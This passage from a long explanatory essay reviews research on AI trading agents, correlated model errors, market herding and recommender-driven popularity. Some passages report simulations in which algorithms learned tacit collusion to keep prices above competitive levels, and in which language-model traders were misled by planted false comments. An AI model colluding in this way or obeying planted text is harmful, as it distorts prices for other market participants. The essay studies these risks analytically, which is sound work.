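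However, publication may not be the main cause of the decline in returns. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) found that published patterns lost about half their returns after the original sample period. Patterns found by mechanically searching 29,000 accounting-based strategies held up about as well as the published ones. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) adds that the decline builds up over roughly ten years. If researchers had simply published lucky results, most of the drop would appear within months of the end of their data.

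*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) compares about 200 published anomalies before and after the end of 2005. The strategy for each anomaly buys the shares it predicts will have higher returns and sells short those it predicts will have lower returns. The table gives the median monthly return before trading costs.

| Period | All US shares | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
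| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Even the remaining 0.07% may be mostly luck. If all the strategies were worthless, their t-statistics (average returns divided by their standard errors) would still have a variance of about 1 by chance. The actual variance for larger companies after 2005 was 1.09. Chen and Welch attribute the decline to investors copying published strategies and to cheaper, faster trading. Algorithms probably helped make trading cheaper and faster, but so did other changes, such as the switch in 2001 to quoting prices in cents instead of fractions. The long decline also weakens the case that ChatGPT caused the fall in Lopez-Lira and Tang's Sharpe ratios, since a news-based strategy might well have become less profitable anyway.

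### What prices still miss

Some public information still seems to reach prices slowly. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, used twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 as summaries of the public text available up to each model's training cutoff. They extracted outlook scores for about 7,000 US shares from each model. Shares with higher scores tended to earn higher returns over the following month, even after adjusting for their existing market valuations and other standard predictors. The link generally grew stronger over longer periods.

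This need not conflict with the evidence on headlines. A program can read one headline almost instantly, but a view of a company's prospects may depend on remarks scattered across thousands of documents. Lehner and Lopez-Lira found a stronger link for companies that many analysts follow, which suggests that the obstacle is the difficulty of combining information rather than a lack of attention. Grossman and Stiglitz would expect this kind of predictability to survive, but it should shrink as AI makes combining information easier. The finding depends on each model knowing nothing from after its cutoff, and *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) warns that contaminated data often undermine tests of this kind. A statistical link with returns may also be too small to cover trading costs.

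AI may also create some predictability, because language models disagree about what news means. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave six models the same headlines from 2023 and 2024. For example, when the cinema company AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models predicted that the news would raise its share price the next day, and two predicted a fall. Where disagreement between models was one standard deviation higher, trading volume the next day was 4.64% higher relative to normal, and returns over the rest of the week were 0.12 percentage points lower. Returns were probably lower because pessimists may find it hard to sell short, so optimists' buying pushes the price too high at first and it then falls. For large companies, more disagreement was also associated with a slower reaction to earnings announcements.

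Ambiguous news would divide human readers too, so disagreement among the models might only reflect disagreement among people. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at unexpected ChatGPT outages. The link between the models' disagreement and later returns was 67% weaker during them, which is fairly good evidence that investors' use of AI contributes to the link.

Other research since ChatGPT's launch fits the idea that information moves prices and that using it well can still be profitable. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which informed trading and the variance of returns within the day both decreased. In another, hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned higher returns, and the more sophisticated funds got most of the gains.

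### What prices reveal about companies

Price informativeness is the extent to which today's prices reveal companies' future earnings or true value. *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2016) measures it by how much of the variation in companies' future earnings current prices can predict. Suppose companies whose share prices are one standard deviation above average, relative to their assets, earn three cents more than average per dollar of assets three years later. Informativeness at three years is then three cents. If high-priced companies earned no more than others, it would be zero.

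Using US data from 1960 to 2014, Bai and colleagues found that share prices had become more informative about earnings three to five years ahead. The increase was concentrated among growth companies and companies with higher institutional ownership or more frequently traded shares, so it may not extend to small, rarely traded companies. The result also depends on the choice of data and measure, since an early version of the study found no increase since 1960. The data end in 2014, so they can't show the effects of language models.

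Still, the later results and those of Chen and Welch together describe a market where price moves became harder to forecast while prices became more informative about the economy. Both can happen because predicting the next price move is different from using the current price to predict the economy. In the earlier example, the share price after one day used to reflect only three fifths of the news about the supplier's customer. With faster readers, it reflects all of that news, so the supplier learns more from checking it, but a trader who arrives that evening can no longer use the news to predict a further price move.

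## What happens when many systems rely on similar models

When traders misread a piece of news in different ways, many of their mistakes cancel out in the price. Fewer cancel if most traders rely on the same few language models. In September 2026, one provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide, according to figures Kohli cites. Companies that build products on these models spread their spending more evenly, but three providers still received 88% of it.

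### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose that N traders each estimate what a share is worth, and the price is the average of their estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance s². The correlation between any two traders' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everybody makes the same one. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances of s² and N × (N − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N²:

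variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] ÷ N² = (1 − r)·s² ÷ N + r·s²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With s² = 1, r = 0.3 and 1,000 traders, the variance is 0.7 ÷ 1,000 + 0.3 = 0.3007. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.001.

| Number of traders | Variance with independent errors | Variance with r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
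| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3007 |

A thousand traders with this modest correlation are together about as accurate as three or four independent traders. The same formula applies to employers who screen applicants with similar software and to an average of several AI forecasts.

The correlation may also change with conditions. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, consider trading programs that pick out the same features of a market but weight them differently, and so can make quite different forecasts in calm times. They show mathematically that sharing features limits how far the forecasts can differ, and they expect the differences to shrink under stress. The idea that this makes markets less stable is still a hypothesis. If it is right, a low correlation in an ordinary month would be poor evidence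 of how correlated the forecasts would be in a crisis.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Some of the clearest measurements come from outside finance, on test questions with known answers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Some of the observed agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would attract people too, rather than from the way developers build the models. Even so, asking a second model to check the first one's work catches fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were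 independent.

Ross and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how much of its orders was a response to the gap and removed that part, because trading on the gap pushes the price towards the true value. They then measured the correlation between what was left of the orders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

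The correlation was higher among more capable models, as ranked by general tests unrelated to trading. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. About half of a single model's variance (0.010 out of 0.021) was common to the models, so by the formula even an unlimited number of such models would remove only the other half.

The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them. What remains after removing the response to the gap may also include sensible reactions to a trend or to analysts' opinions, as well as error. A higher correlation does not always make the crowd less accurate. If better models raise r from 0.3 to 0.5 but halve s² from 1 to 0.5, the part of the error that averaging can't remove falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

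### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues also placed language models in a simulated market for a single share, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and then dropped to 90. The other traders bought and sold at random. As copies of a language model replaced more of the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. Acting alike helped in this case because the models were mostly right. When only language models traded, the average gap between the price and the true value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

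In another version, every agent read eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. The average gap between the price and the true value then grew with the share of language models, reaching five to seven times its level in a market of random traders. Only 42–68% of the models' orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were generic and mixed.

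This is a severe test, because real rumours seldom reach every trader without anyone contradicting them. Ross and colleagues did not give people the same comments, so the result does not show that language models are easier to mislead than people. But it shows that the same traders can make prices more or less accurate depending on what they all read. Using models from several companies would probably offer little protection against a story that misleads all of them.

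### Similar opinions and synchronised selling

In Kohli's simulation of AI advisers that manage clients' savings, correlated opinions about companies do less damage to the market as a whole than a rule that cuts all shareholdings when volatility rises. An adviser that comes to prefer one company's shares usually pays for them by selling another's. If thousands of advisers share the preference, the first company's share price rises and the second's falls, but the market index hardly moves. The volatility rule makes the advisers reduce all their holdings at the same time.

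Kohli tested this by making the advisers act more strongly on their opinions. The most extreme five-day moves they caused in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.9%, but the worst falls they caused in the whole market stayed at about 1.9%.

Kohli gave the advisers different thresholds for selling, spread their trades over five days and capped their total daily trading once it became heavy. Together, these changes reduced the worst market-wide falls by 63%. Replacing today's concentrated market with one split equally among ten model providers changed those falls by only 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

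However, having more providers did limit the damage when only one of them failed. A false signal that reached only the largest provider's advisers, about 80% of the total, lowered the market by as much as 1.05%. When the signal reached only the advisers of one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 0.19%. A signal that misled all providers lowered the market by 1.2–1.3%, however many providers there were.

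Kohli's simulation takes the correlation between models from Ross and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence that models behave alike. Its advisers are also sets of fixed rules rather than language models, and large-scale data on trading by real AI advisers do not yet exist. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. Asking a chatbot about a share is also very different from letting it sell the share automatically.

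### What investment records show

Large US investment managers must report their shareholdings every quarter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) used these reports to see whether portfolios became more alike as managers adopted AI. Their similarity score is 0 for two managers with no holdings in common and 1 for two that hold the same shares in the same proportions. They also used a mathematical model to calculate how greater similarity would affect losses in a crisis. Their figures range from direct measurements to model outputs.

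| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of portfolios | 0.089 in 2013–2016, 0.100 in 2016–2022 | Measured from filings |
| Overlap between managers' ten largest holdings | 38%, then 52% | Measured from filings |
| Correlation between the signals of AI-using managers | 0.60 | Estimated indirectly from their returns |
| Feedback from prices to companies' underlying value | 0.28 | Estimated indirectly from how long mispricing lasts |
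| Increase in extreme losses | 18–54% | Implied by the model |
| Largest 15-minute fall in Japanese shares in August 2024 | 8.5% | Generated by the model |

The increase in portfolio similarity is real but small, and AI may not be the main cause. Index funds grew over the same years, and when the share prices of a few giant companies rise, portfolios become more alike even if nobody trades. Meng and Chen controlled for index investing and for holdings of the largest companies in further tests, and they call their causal evidence suggestive. Their main comparison ends in 2022, so it provides almost no evidence about today's language models. Similarity rose from a normal 0.098 to 0.131 in the middle of 2020. This fits the idea that investors converge in a crisis, but the pandemic also gave them all the same reasons to buy and sell.

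The estimate of 18–54% is much less secure. It comes from the formula for a fall that causes further falls, 1 ÷ (1 − k), with k between 0.15 and 0.35. In Meng and Chen's model, k is zero unless prices affect companies' underlying value, however similar the managers' signals are. They estimated this effect from how persistent the gaps are between share prices and values based on analysts' forecasts. They acknowledge that such gaps can also persist because investors are still learning about a company. The estimate therefore shows what would follow if their model were right, and nobody has observed AI enlarging losses by that amount.

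Financial supervisors have warned about the same danger. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, cite a 2025 Bank of England report on how market concentration might lead AI traders to act alike. They also cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund report that lists herding among the most frequently named risks of generative AI in capital markets. These warnings are judgements about what could go wrong, not measurements of an effect, and they come from institutions whose job is to look for trouble early. They do justify collecting better data.

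### AI traders in laboratory markets

Laboratory experiments often find that AI traders are steadier than people. In one classic experiment, participants trade a share that pays random dividends and whose value, 14 units, anyone can calculate. Groups of people tend to bid up the price before it crashes. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this market with 20 copies of the same language model at a time. The typical gap between price and value was 0.7 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models. The gap was about 21 units for the average price across 19 human markets.

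*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used nearly the same design with 14 models and emphasised how much the agents resembled human speculators. After prices rose, the agents predicted further rises, even though the share's true value never changed. The typical gap between price and true value ranged from almost zero for DeepSeek V3 to about 11 units for Llama 3.1 70B. With a newer version of the same Llama model, the gap was only a fraction of a unit. The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since even the worst model's gap in the second was only about half as large as the gap for people in the first.

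Ouyang and Sui could also shrink or enlarge bubbles by telling the agents to avoid or embrace particular habits. The instructions a company writes for its AI product may therefore matter as much as the model, and those instructions are the same for every customer.

Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested directly for herding, which they define as ignoring private information to follow the market. They used AI agents to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run with financial professionals. Each trader saw what others had done and got a private hint, right 70% of the time, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. The AI agents never herded. When everybody knew that the asset's value had changed, they followed their own hints in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. When there was doubt about whether it had changed, they did so in 97%,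 compared with 51% for the professionals.

In the version with doubt, though, this independence was often a mistake. Following other traders would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of the AI agents' decisions. In one case, most earlier traders had bought, and the price was 62. For the scenario in which its hint was bad, Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 30 because it ignored the earlier trades. Taking them into account would have given 83. The agents herded in 47% of decisions when Hansen and Lee guided them to maximise profit. More capable models might herd without guidance, so this independence may not last.

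Traders can also act alike without copying each other. In this experiment each agent received its own hint, but agents in a real market may all read the same news. Hansen and Lee found a mistake that many agents would share. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the share of rational decisions fell from 99% to 51%, and in a quarter of cases the agents did the opposite of what their hints implied.

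### Learning algorithms, panics and collusion

The type of AI can determine whether investors act together. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. Withdrawing pays 1. Suppose staying pays 1.2 if nobody else withdraws. It then pays only about 0.79 if the other 29 withdraw, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss. Each investor should therefore stay if the others stay and leave if they leave, as in a bank run.

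Anand and colleagues first used Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm keeps a running score for each action and usually chooses the one with the highest score. After 500,000 rounds of practice, the algorithms mostly acted together, staying in the fund when its prospects were above a certain level and leaving when they were below it. But when the fund could default and pay nothing, they often left even when staying was better on average. A few bad outcomes lowered the score for staying, and the algorithms then tried staying too rarely to learn that it usually paid off.

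The default risk did not have this effect on language models, which worked out the average payoff from the description. They had trouble guessing what the other investors would do. Some copies of DeepSeek's R1 left the fund and others stayed, even though all of them received the same instructions and ran at a setting that minimises randomness. When each copy received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's prospects, their expectations about each other became more alike and their decisions more consistent. Sharing a model is therefore not enough to make agents act together, and giving them different information does not always make their decisions diverge.

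Algorithms may also learn to act together for profit. Anand and colleagues review experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, a result known as tacit collusion. They also cite evidence from simulated financial markets, including *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025). Traders who have the same good news about a share could gain by all buying slowly, because a rush to buy would raise the price before they had finished. The price would then be less informative because it would take longer to reflect the news, but anyone who had the news could predict the next price move more easily.

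This is the reverse of what happens when well-informed traders compete. It also differs from the bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's markets, where the agents pushed prices away from their true value because they shared a habit, not because they sought joint gain. All of this trading evidence comes from simulations, so it does not show how often real trading programs collude.

### Predicting a crowd that shares a model

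A shared model can make a crowd both less accurate and easier to predict. In the example with 1,000 traders, the average error has a variance of 0.3007, of which 0.3 comes from the part all traders share. An observer who can run the same model on the same information can learn that part, which leaves a variance of 0.0007. The crowd's predictability for this observer is therefore 1 − 0.0007/0.3007, or about 0.998. For an observer who knows nothing about the model, it is 0.

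That is the best case, because the observer would need the right version of the model, the companies' private instructions and the data that the agents read. Running the model would show what the crowd will do, but not what the share is worth. To predict when the price will return to its true value, the observer also needs an estimate of that value that doesn't repeat the crowd's mistake.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found some support in *Machine Spirits* for the idea that identical agents are easier to predict. They tested 15 language models in a market with six traders, where the price depends on the traders' own forecasts and the true value is 60. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. When all six traders were the same model, 14 of the 15 models either formed a bubble in every run or never formed one, while Qwen3-32B formed bubbles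 in 40% of runs. Knowing which model was trading was therefore usually enough to predict whether a bubble would form, although several models had only six runs.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Each had behaved consistently on its own, and only two had formed bubbles. Together they formed bubbles in about half of 50 runs. An observer who knew which models were present could have done little better than give each run a 50% chance of a bubble, which gives a Brier score of about 0.25 and a predictability of about 0. Variety among models, which Meng and Chen recommend as a protection against crashes, made this market harder to predict. A market with thousands of traders might be less erratic, since one unusual forecast would have less influence on the price.

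A participant can also exploit a predictable crowd. When Saxena and colleagues put one copy of Gemini 3 Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, Gemini first forecast the true value, then began to work out how the other models were forecasting. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for each of the others. A perfect forecast would have earned 1,300, so Gemini predicted the other models only in part. Its forecasts also affected the price, and bubbles burst faster than in markets with six copies of Qwen3-14B.

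Knowing the models may matter less than knowing how much their users trade. Kohli simulated 240 economies with different mixes of AI advisers and tried to predict the worst market falls that the advisers would cause in the second half of each simulation. A measure based on the advisers' total trading in the first half, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices had a predictability of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the advisers' share of the market and about zero for the concentration of model providers. Supervisors would have to combine trading data from competing platforms to use such a measure in a real market, and Kohli proposes a way to do this without revealing any client's trades.

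## Recommender systems and sudden shifts of attention

People who look at the same ranked feed can end up clicking on the same few posts, much as traders who share a model can make the same mistakes. Recommender systems base their rankings partly on how earlier users responded to each post, song or video, so a handful of early clicks can affect what millions of people see later. This makes it hard to predict in advance which items will become popular, but easier once the early clicks have come in.

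### How early clicks turn into popularity

When a user clicks on a video, the recommender treats the click as a sign that other people will like the video and moves it up the list. More people look at the top of a list than at the bottom, so the video gets more clicks, which raise its rank again, even if viewers would have liked a lower-ranked one just as much.

Researchers have found both halves of this loop on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on posts. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, followed 10,000 posts on the site's popular feed, which has the same order for all users. A post with twice as many recent votes as an otherwise similar one had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. To test the other half, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, asked 585 people to choose posts from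 screenshots of the feed. When a post moved from the top to between sixth and tenth place, the odds that someone would choose it fell by about 40%. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

When viewers favor what is already popular, chance can give one of two equally good videos most of the clicks. In a simple example, each video starts with one click, and each new viewer clicks on one of them with a probability equal to its share of the clicks so far. If the first viewer picks video A, it has two of the three clicks, so the next viewer picks it with a probability of two thirds. After 98 viewers, A is equally likely to have any number of the 100 clicks from 1 to 99. There is about an even chance that one of the videos has at least three quarters of the clicks. If viewers ignored earlier clicks and were equally likely to choose either video, the chance of such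 a lopsided result would be less than one in a million.

The share of clicks that A ends up with in the long run is impossible to predict before the first viewer arrives, but it soon becomes easy:

predictability after n viewers = n ÷ (n + 2)

This gives 0 at the start, 0.8 after eight viewers and 0.98 after 98.

In reality some videos are better than others. Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, add quality to a model of channels competing for users:

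attention = α × engagement by the user's contacts + β × the channel's share of all engagement + γ × quality

The three weights add up to 1. If quality has no weight, one channel eventually takes all the attention. Giving quality any weight prevents permanent dominance, but if the weight is small, one channel can dominate for a long time before attention shifts to another by chance. An observer who expected the leader to stay ahead would be right nearly all the time but would miss the sudden switch, which needs no outside event to trigger it. Ravazzi and colleagues found similar patterns in YouTube data, but they built the model to explain popularity, not to forecast it.

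### Parallel worlds in the Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether the same songs would become hits if history started over, which normally can't be observed. Their website, the Music Lab, let 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world.

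The researchers measured each song's unpredictability as the average gap between its shares of downloads in every pair of worlds, then averaged these scores over all the songs. For example, if a song got 2%, 5% and 11% of downloads in three worlds, the gaps would be 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, and the song would score 6. For comparison, they repeatedly split the people who saw no download counts into two random halves and measured the gap between each song's shares in the two halves.

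In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. Their success was less predictable when people could see the download counts. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and their success became even less predictable. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

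Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each one. Participants were not randomly assigned between the experiments, and the proportion of women rose from 36% to 74%, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The measure also captures how much results differed between worlds, not how much a forecast could improve on a baseline. The gap between hits and flops widened too, which by itself would give a forecaster more variation to explain. However, Salganik and colleagues also found that success became harder to predict from a song's quality, so the larger differences between worlds were probably not just a result of bigger hits.

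False popularity can also have lasting effects. Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' true order of popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A more recent experiment let people create things as well as choose them. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), 1,008 participants picked a small black-and-white image, edited it and added the result to a collection for the next person. The experiment used 128 separate collections, and in half the conditions people could see how often others had chosen each image. Seeing these counts made success more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69 (0 is complete equality and 1 is the maximum inequality). It also made people edit more cautiously, and the collections changed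 more slowly. Slower change should make it easier to forecast the next images from the current ones, even if nobody can foresee which early image will set the direction.

### How the ranking rule matters

In the Music Lab's second experiment, the most downloaded songs had both the highest download counts and the best positions, so two influences acted together. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) tested whether a different ranking could make success more predictable while keeping the counts. They showed 1,621 people a list of ten science stories and let each person read one and recommend it. They randomly assigned people to one of four ways of presenting the list and ran four worlds of about 100 people for each. They measured a story's quality by the share of its readers who recommended it.

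| Order of the stories | Popularity shown | Top story's average share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Yes | 50% |
| Highest quality first | Yes | 35% |
| Highest quality first | No | 27% |
| Random | No | 19% |

When stories were ranked by number of recommendations, a different story won in each of the four worlds. In two of them, the winner was the first story anyone had recommended. When stories were ranked by quality, with popularity still visible, one of two stories of about equal quality won in every world. Unpredictability was significantly lower than under the popularity ranking, though one story still got far more recommendations than the rest.

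Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that unpredictability depends on how a site uses social influence and is not inherent in it. The ranking clearly matters, but this conclusion goes a little too far. In the Music Lab's first experiment, seeing the counts made success more unpredictable even though the songs were in random order. Abeliuk and colleagues also had too few worlds to show that their quality ranking removed all of the extra unpredictability. They used four worlds for each ranking and estimate that a proper comparison with the random order would take 16.

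Another problem is that the quality estimates used pooled data from all 16 worlds, so at any moment every world with the quality ranking had its stories in the same order. This alone would make the worlds turn out alike, whether or not the order reflected quality. A real platform has only one world to learn from, but it has far more users and could estimate the quality of new items by showing them in random positions for a while.

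Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, compared six ranking rules in a simulated social network of 1,000 users over 30 days. Users reacted to posts at random, so no post was better than another. For each rule, the researchers measured how many posts appeared in anyone's feed and how strongly a post's early reactions correlated with its later exposure. A correlation of 1 means that ranking posts by early reactions gives the same order as ranking them by later exposure.

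| Ranking rule | Posts that anyone saw | Correlation between early reactions and later exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 38.5% | Not meaningful, since posts vanish too soon |
| Most popular first | 1.8% | 0.98 after two hours |
| Posts liked by similar users | 99.4% | Below 0.03 |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 93.1% | Below 0.15 |
| Followed accounts, most popular first | 74.3% | Up to about 0.77 |
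| Weighted mix of signals | 97.6% | Below 0.24 |

Under the global popularity ranking, chance alone determined the winners, but an observer could identify them almost perfectly after two hours. When the recommender instead showed posts liked by similar users, early reactions were nearly useless for forecasting, but exposure was much more even. Real users have shared tastes, so recommenders of this kind may favour popular items more in practice than they did here. Morini and colleagues designed the six rules to isolate simple mechanisms and do not present them as models of any actual platform.

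### Evidence from large platforms

Data from Spotify provide evidence that people influence each other's choices outside the laboratory. In *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025) used data from 2016 to study what happened when a user added an artist and that user's followers could see it. Within a week, the followers were 3.6 times as likely to add the artist as similar users without such exposure. Ignoring similarities in taste would have given a factor of 9.6, because people tend to follow others who like the same music. Only about one in 860 exposures led someone to add the artist.

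Spotify's own recommendations could have produced the same pattern by suggesting an artist to both people. Arvidsson and colleagues checked this using Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist that comes out on Mondays. When they left out artists that users added on Mondays or Tuesdays, the result hardly changed, which suggests that the playlist was not responsible.

They then simulated 500 listeners to see when such influence would make hits unpredictable from people's original tastes. Even when influence was strong, if listeners followed only people with identical tastes, the most popular artists were those that everybody's tastes would have suggested. Surprising hits emerged when listeners followed people whose tastes partly overlapped with their own, since those people introduced them to music that was new but not too strange. A recommender that sticks closely to each user's past choices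 might therefore keep hits more predictable than one that broadens those choices, although the simulation did not include a recommender. Recommenders may also change people's tastes.

Large platforms have run randomised experiments on their recommenders, but mostly to answer other questions. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, describes a January 2021 experiment on a video platform that now has more than 380 million daily users. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform stopped recommending videos by some of its most popular creators. These users spent 1.34% less time watching videos and uploaded 2.71% more of their own than a control group of the same size. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group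 saw more recommendations of one kind of title, such as films instead of series, to check a model of how recommendations change what people watch.

Abeliuk and colleagues therefore provide the best direct evidence, because they randomised the ranking and measured unpredictability. Their market had only ten stories, however, and no experiment on a large platform appears to have done both. Giving half of a platform's users a new recommender, the usual design, would not be enough to measure predictability, because both halves still add clicks to the same counts and see many of the same hits. The platform would have to divide its users into many separate worlds, as the Music Lab did, and keep each world's popularity counts apart for weeks, which few companies would have a commercial reason to do.

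### Forecasting a cascade

A cascade is a chain of shares in which one person passes on a post and some of their followers pass it on again. Its size is difficult to forecast before it starts, and Martin and colleagues' best model of Twitter cascades explained less than half of the variance. They distinguish such forecasts from "peeking", which means predicting the rest of a process after watching its first part. For example, a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total revenue, but it comes too late to help a studio decide which film to make.

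*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) tested whether a cascade that had reached five shares would reach ten, the median final size for such cascades. A simple statistical model was right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues describe a study of Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter in which almost all of the ability to predict popularity came from the speed of early spread, as one would expect from the example with two videos.

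Early shares are more informative about some kinds of post than others. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025) used the first tweets about real and fake news stories to predict which stories would spread most widely. It reports AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen widely shared story above a randomly chosen less widely shared one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Stories and target | AUC after the first tweet | AUC after ten tweets |
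|---|---|---|
| Real news, top half | 0.578 | 0.727 |
| Real news, top 5% | 0.685 | 0.907 |
| Fake news, top half | 0.574 | 0.665 |
| Fake news, top 5% | 0.661 | 0.537 |

Ten tweets were enough to pick out most of the biggest real news stories, but forecasts for the most widely shared fake stories got worse as more tweets came in. Only one story in twenty belongs to this latter group, so the drop may be partly noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that works for ordinary news will also catch viral falsehoods. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026) tests whether adding the timing and shape of sharing in a cascade's first 30 minutes improves a forecast based only on the amount of early activity.

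The shape of a cascade can also be hard to forecast early on. Wu (2026), in *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow*, analysed about 58,000 cascades and tried to predict how strongly sharing ran in one direction. With less than 30% of a cascade visible, 51–72% of the predictions were within 20% of the true value, rising to more than 80% of predictions with 50–60% visible. A forecaster watching a live cascade has a further disadvantage, because they don't know how much of it they have seen while it is still growing.

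Platforms can make better use of these results than outsiders can, because platforms see the first clicks and shares as they happen. The results are of little help to a company or government that wants to know which topic will dominate public debate next month, because the cascade has not started yet.

### Faster turnover of attention

Topics may also be gaining and losing attention faster. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) found in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* that hashtags that reached Twitter's daily top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Attention also rose and fell more steeply than before.

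Faster turnover shortens the time over which a forecast is useful. As a rough illustration, suppose that interest in a topic fades exponentially, like the series with random shocks described at the start, and that these two figures are its average lifetimes. The predictability of interest six hours ahead would then fall from about 0.50 to 0.36. Predictability would not change if the forecaster instead looked ahead by a fixed fraction of the topic's average lifetime, because the process has only sped up.

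Recommenders are unlikely to be the main cause of this trend. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found similar acceleration in more than a century of phrases from books and several decades of cinema ticket sales, and most of both periods predates recommenders. Twitter began ranking users' main feeds by algorithm only in 2016, although it already listed trending topics. Attention to Wikipedia articles and scientific papers did not speed up similarly. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain the trend with a model in which people produce more and more content that competes for limited attention. Recommenders could still add to the effect by making it easier to find the next topic, but these data cannot show how much.

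### GameStop and Silicon Valley Bank

Sudden attention can also move share prices. In January 2021, users of WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, encouraged each other to buy shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops. Many professional investors had sold the shares short, and some had to buy them back as the price rose. The price went from about $17 on 8 January to a peak of $483 on 28 January. That day several brokers restricted purchases, and the shares closed 44% lower than the day before.

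Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in October 2021 that the number of accounts trading the shares each day rose from fewer than 10,000 at the beginning of January to nearly 900,000 on 27 January. Short sellers buying back shares accounted for only a small part of total purchases, so wider enthusiasm for the shares probably did more to keep the price high. The account numbers do not separate the effect of Reddit from that of news coverage, a tweet by Elon Musk or the rising price itself, and they do not show how many people bought because Reddit's ranking showed them a post.

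The GameStop episode was hard to forecast for much the same reason that cascades are. Anyone could see that short sellers had made unusually large bets against the company, but this did not show whether or when a crowd would form. Once the crowd had formed, its growth was easy to see. The brokers' restrictions then changed the course of events, and a forecast based on the number of posts would have missed them.

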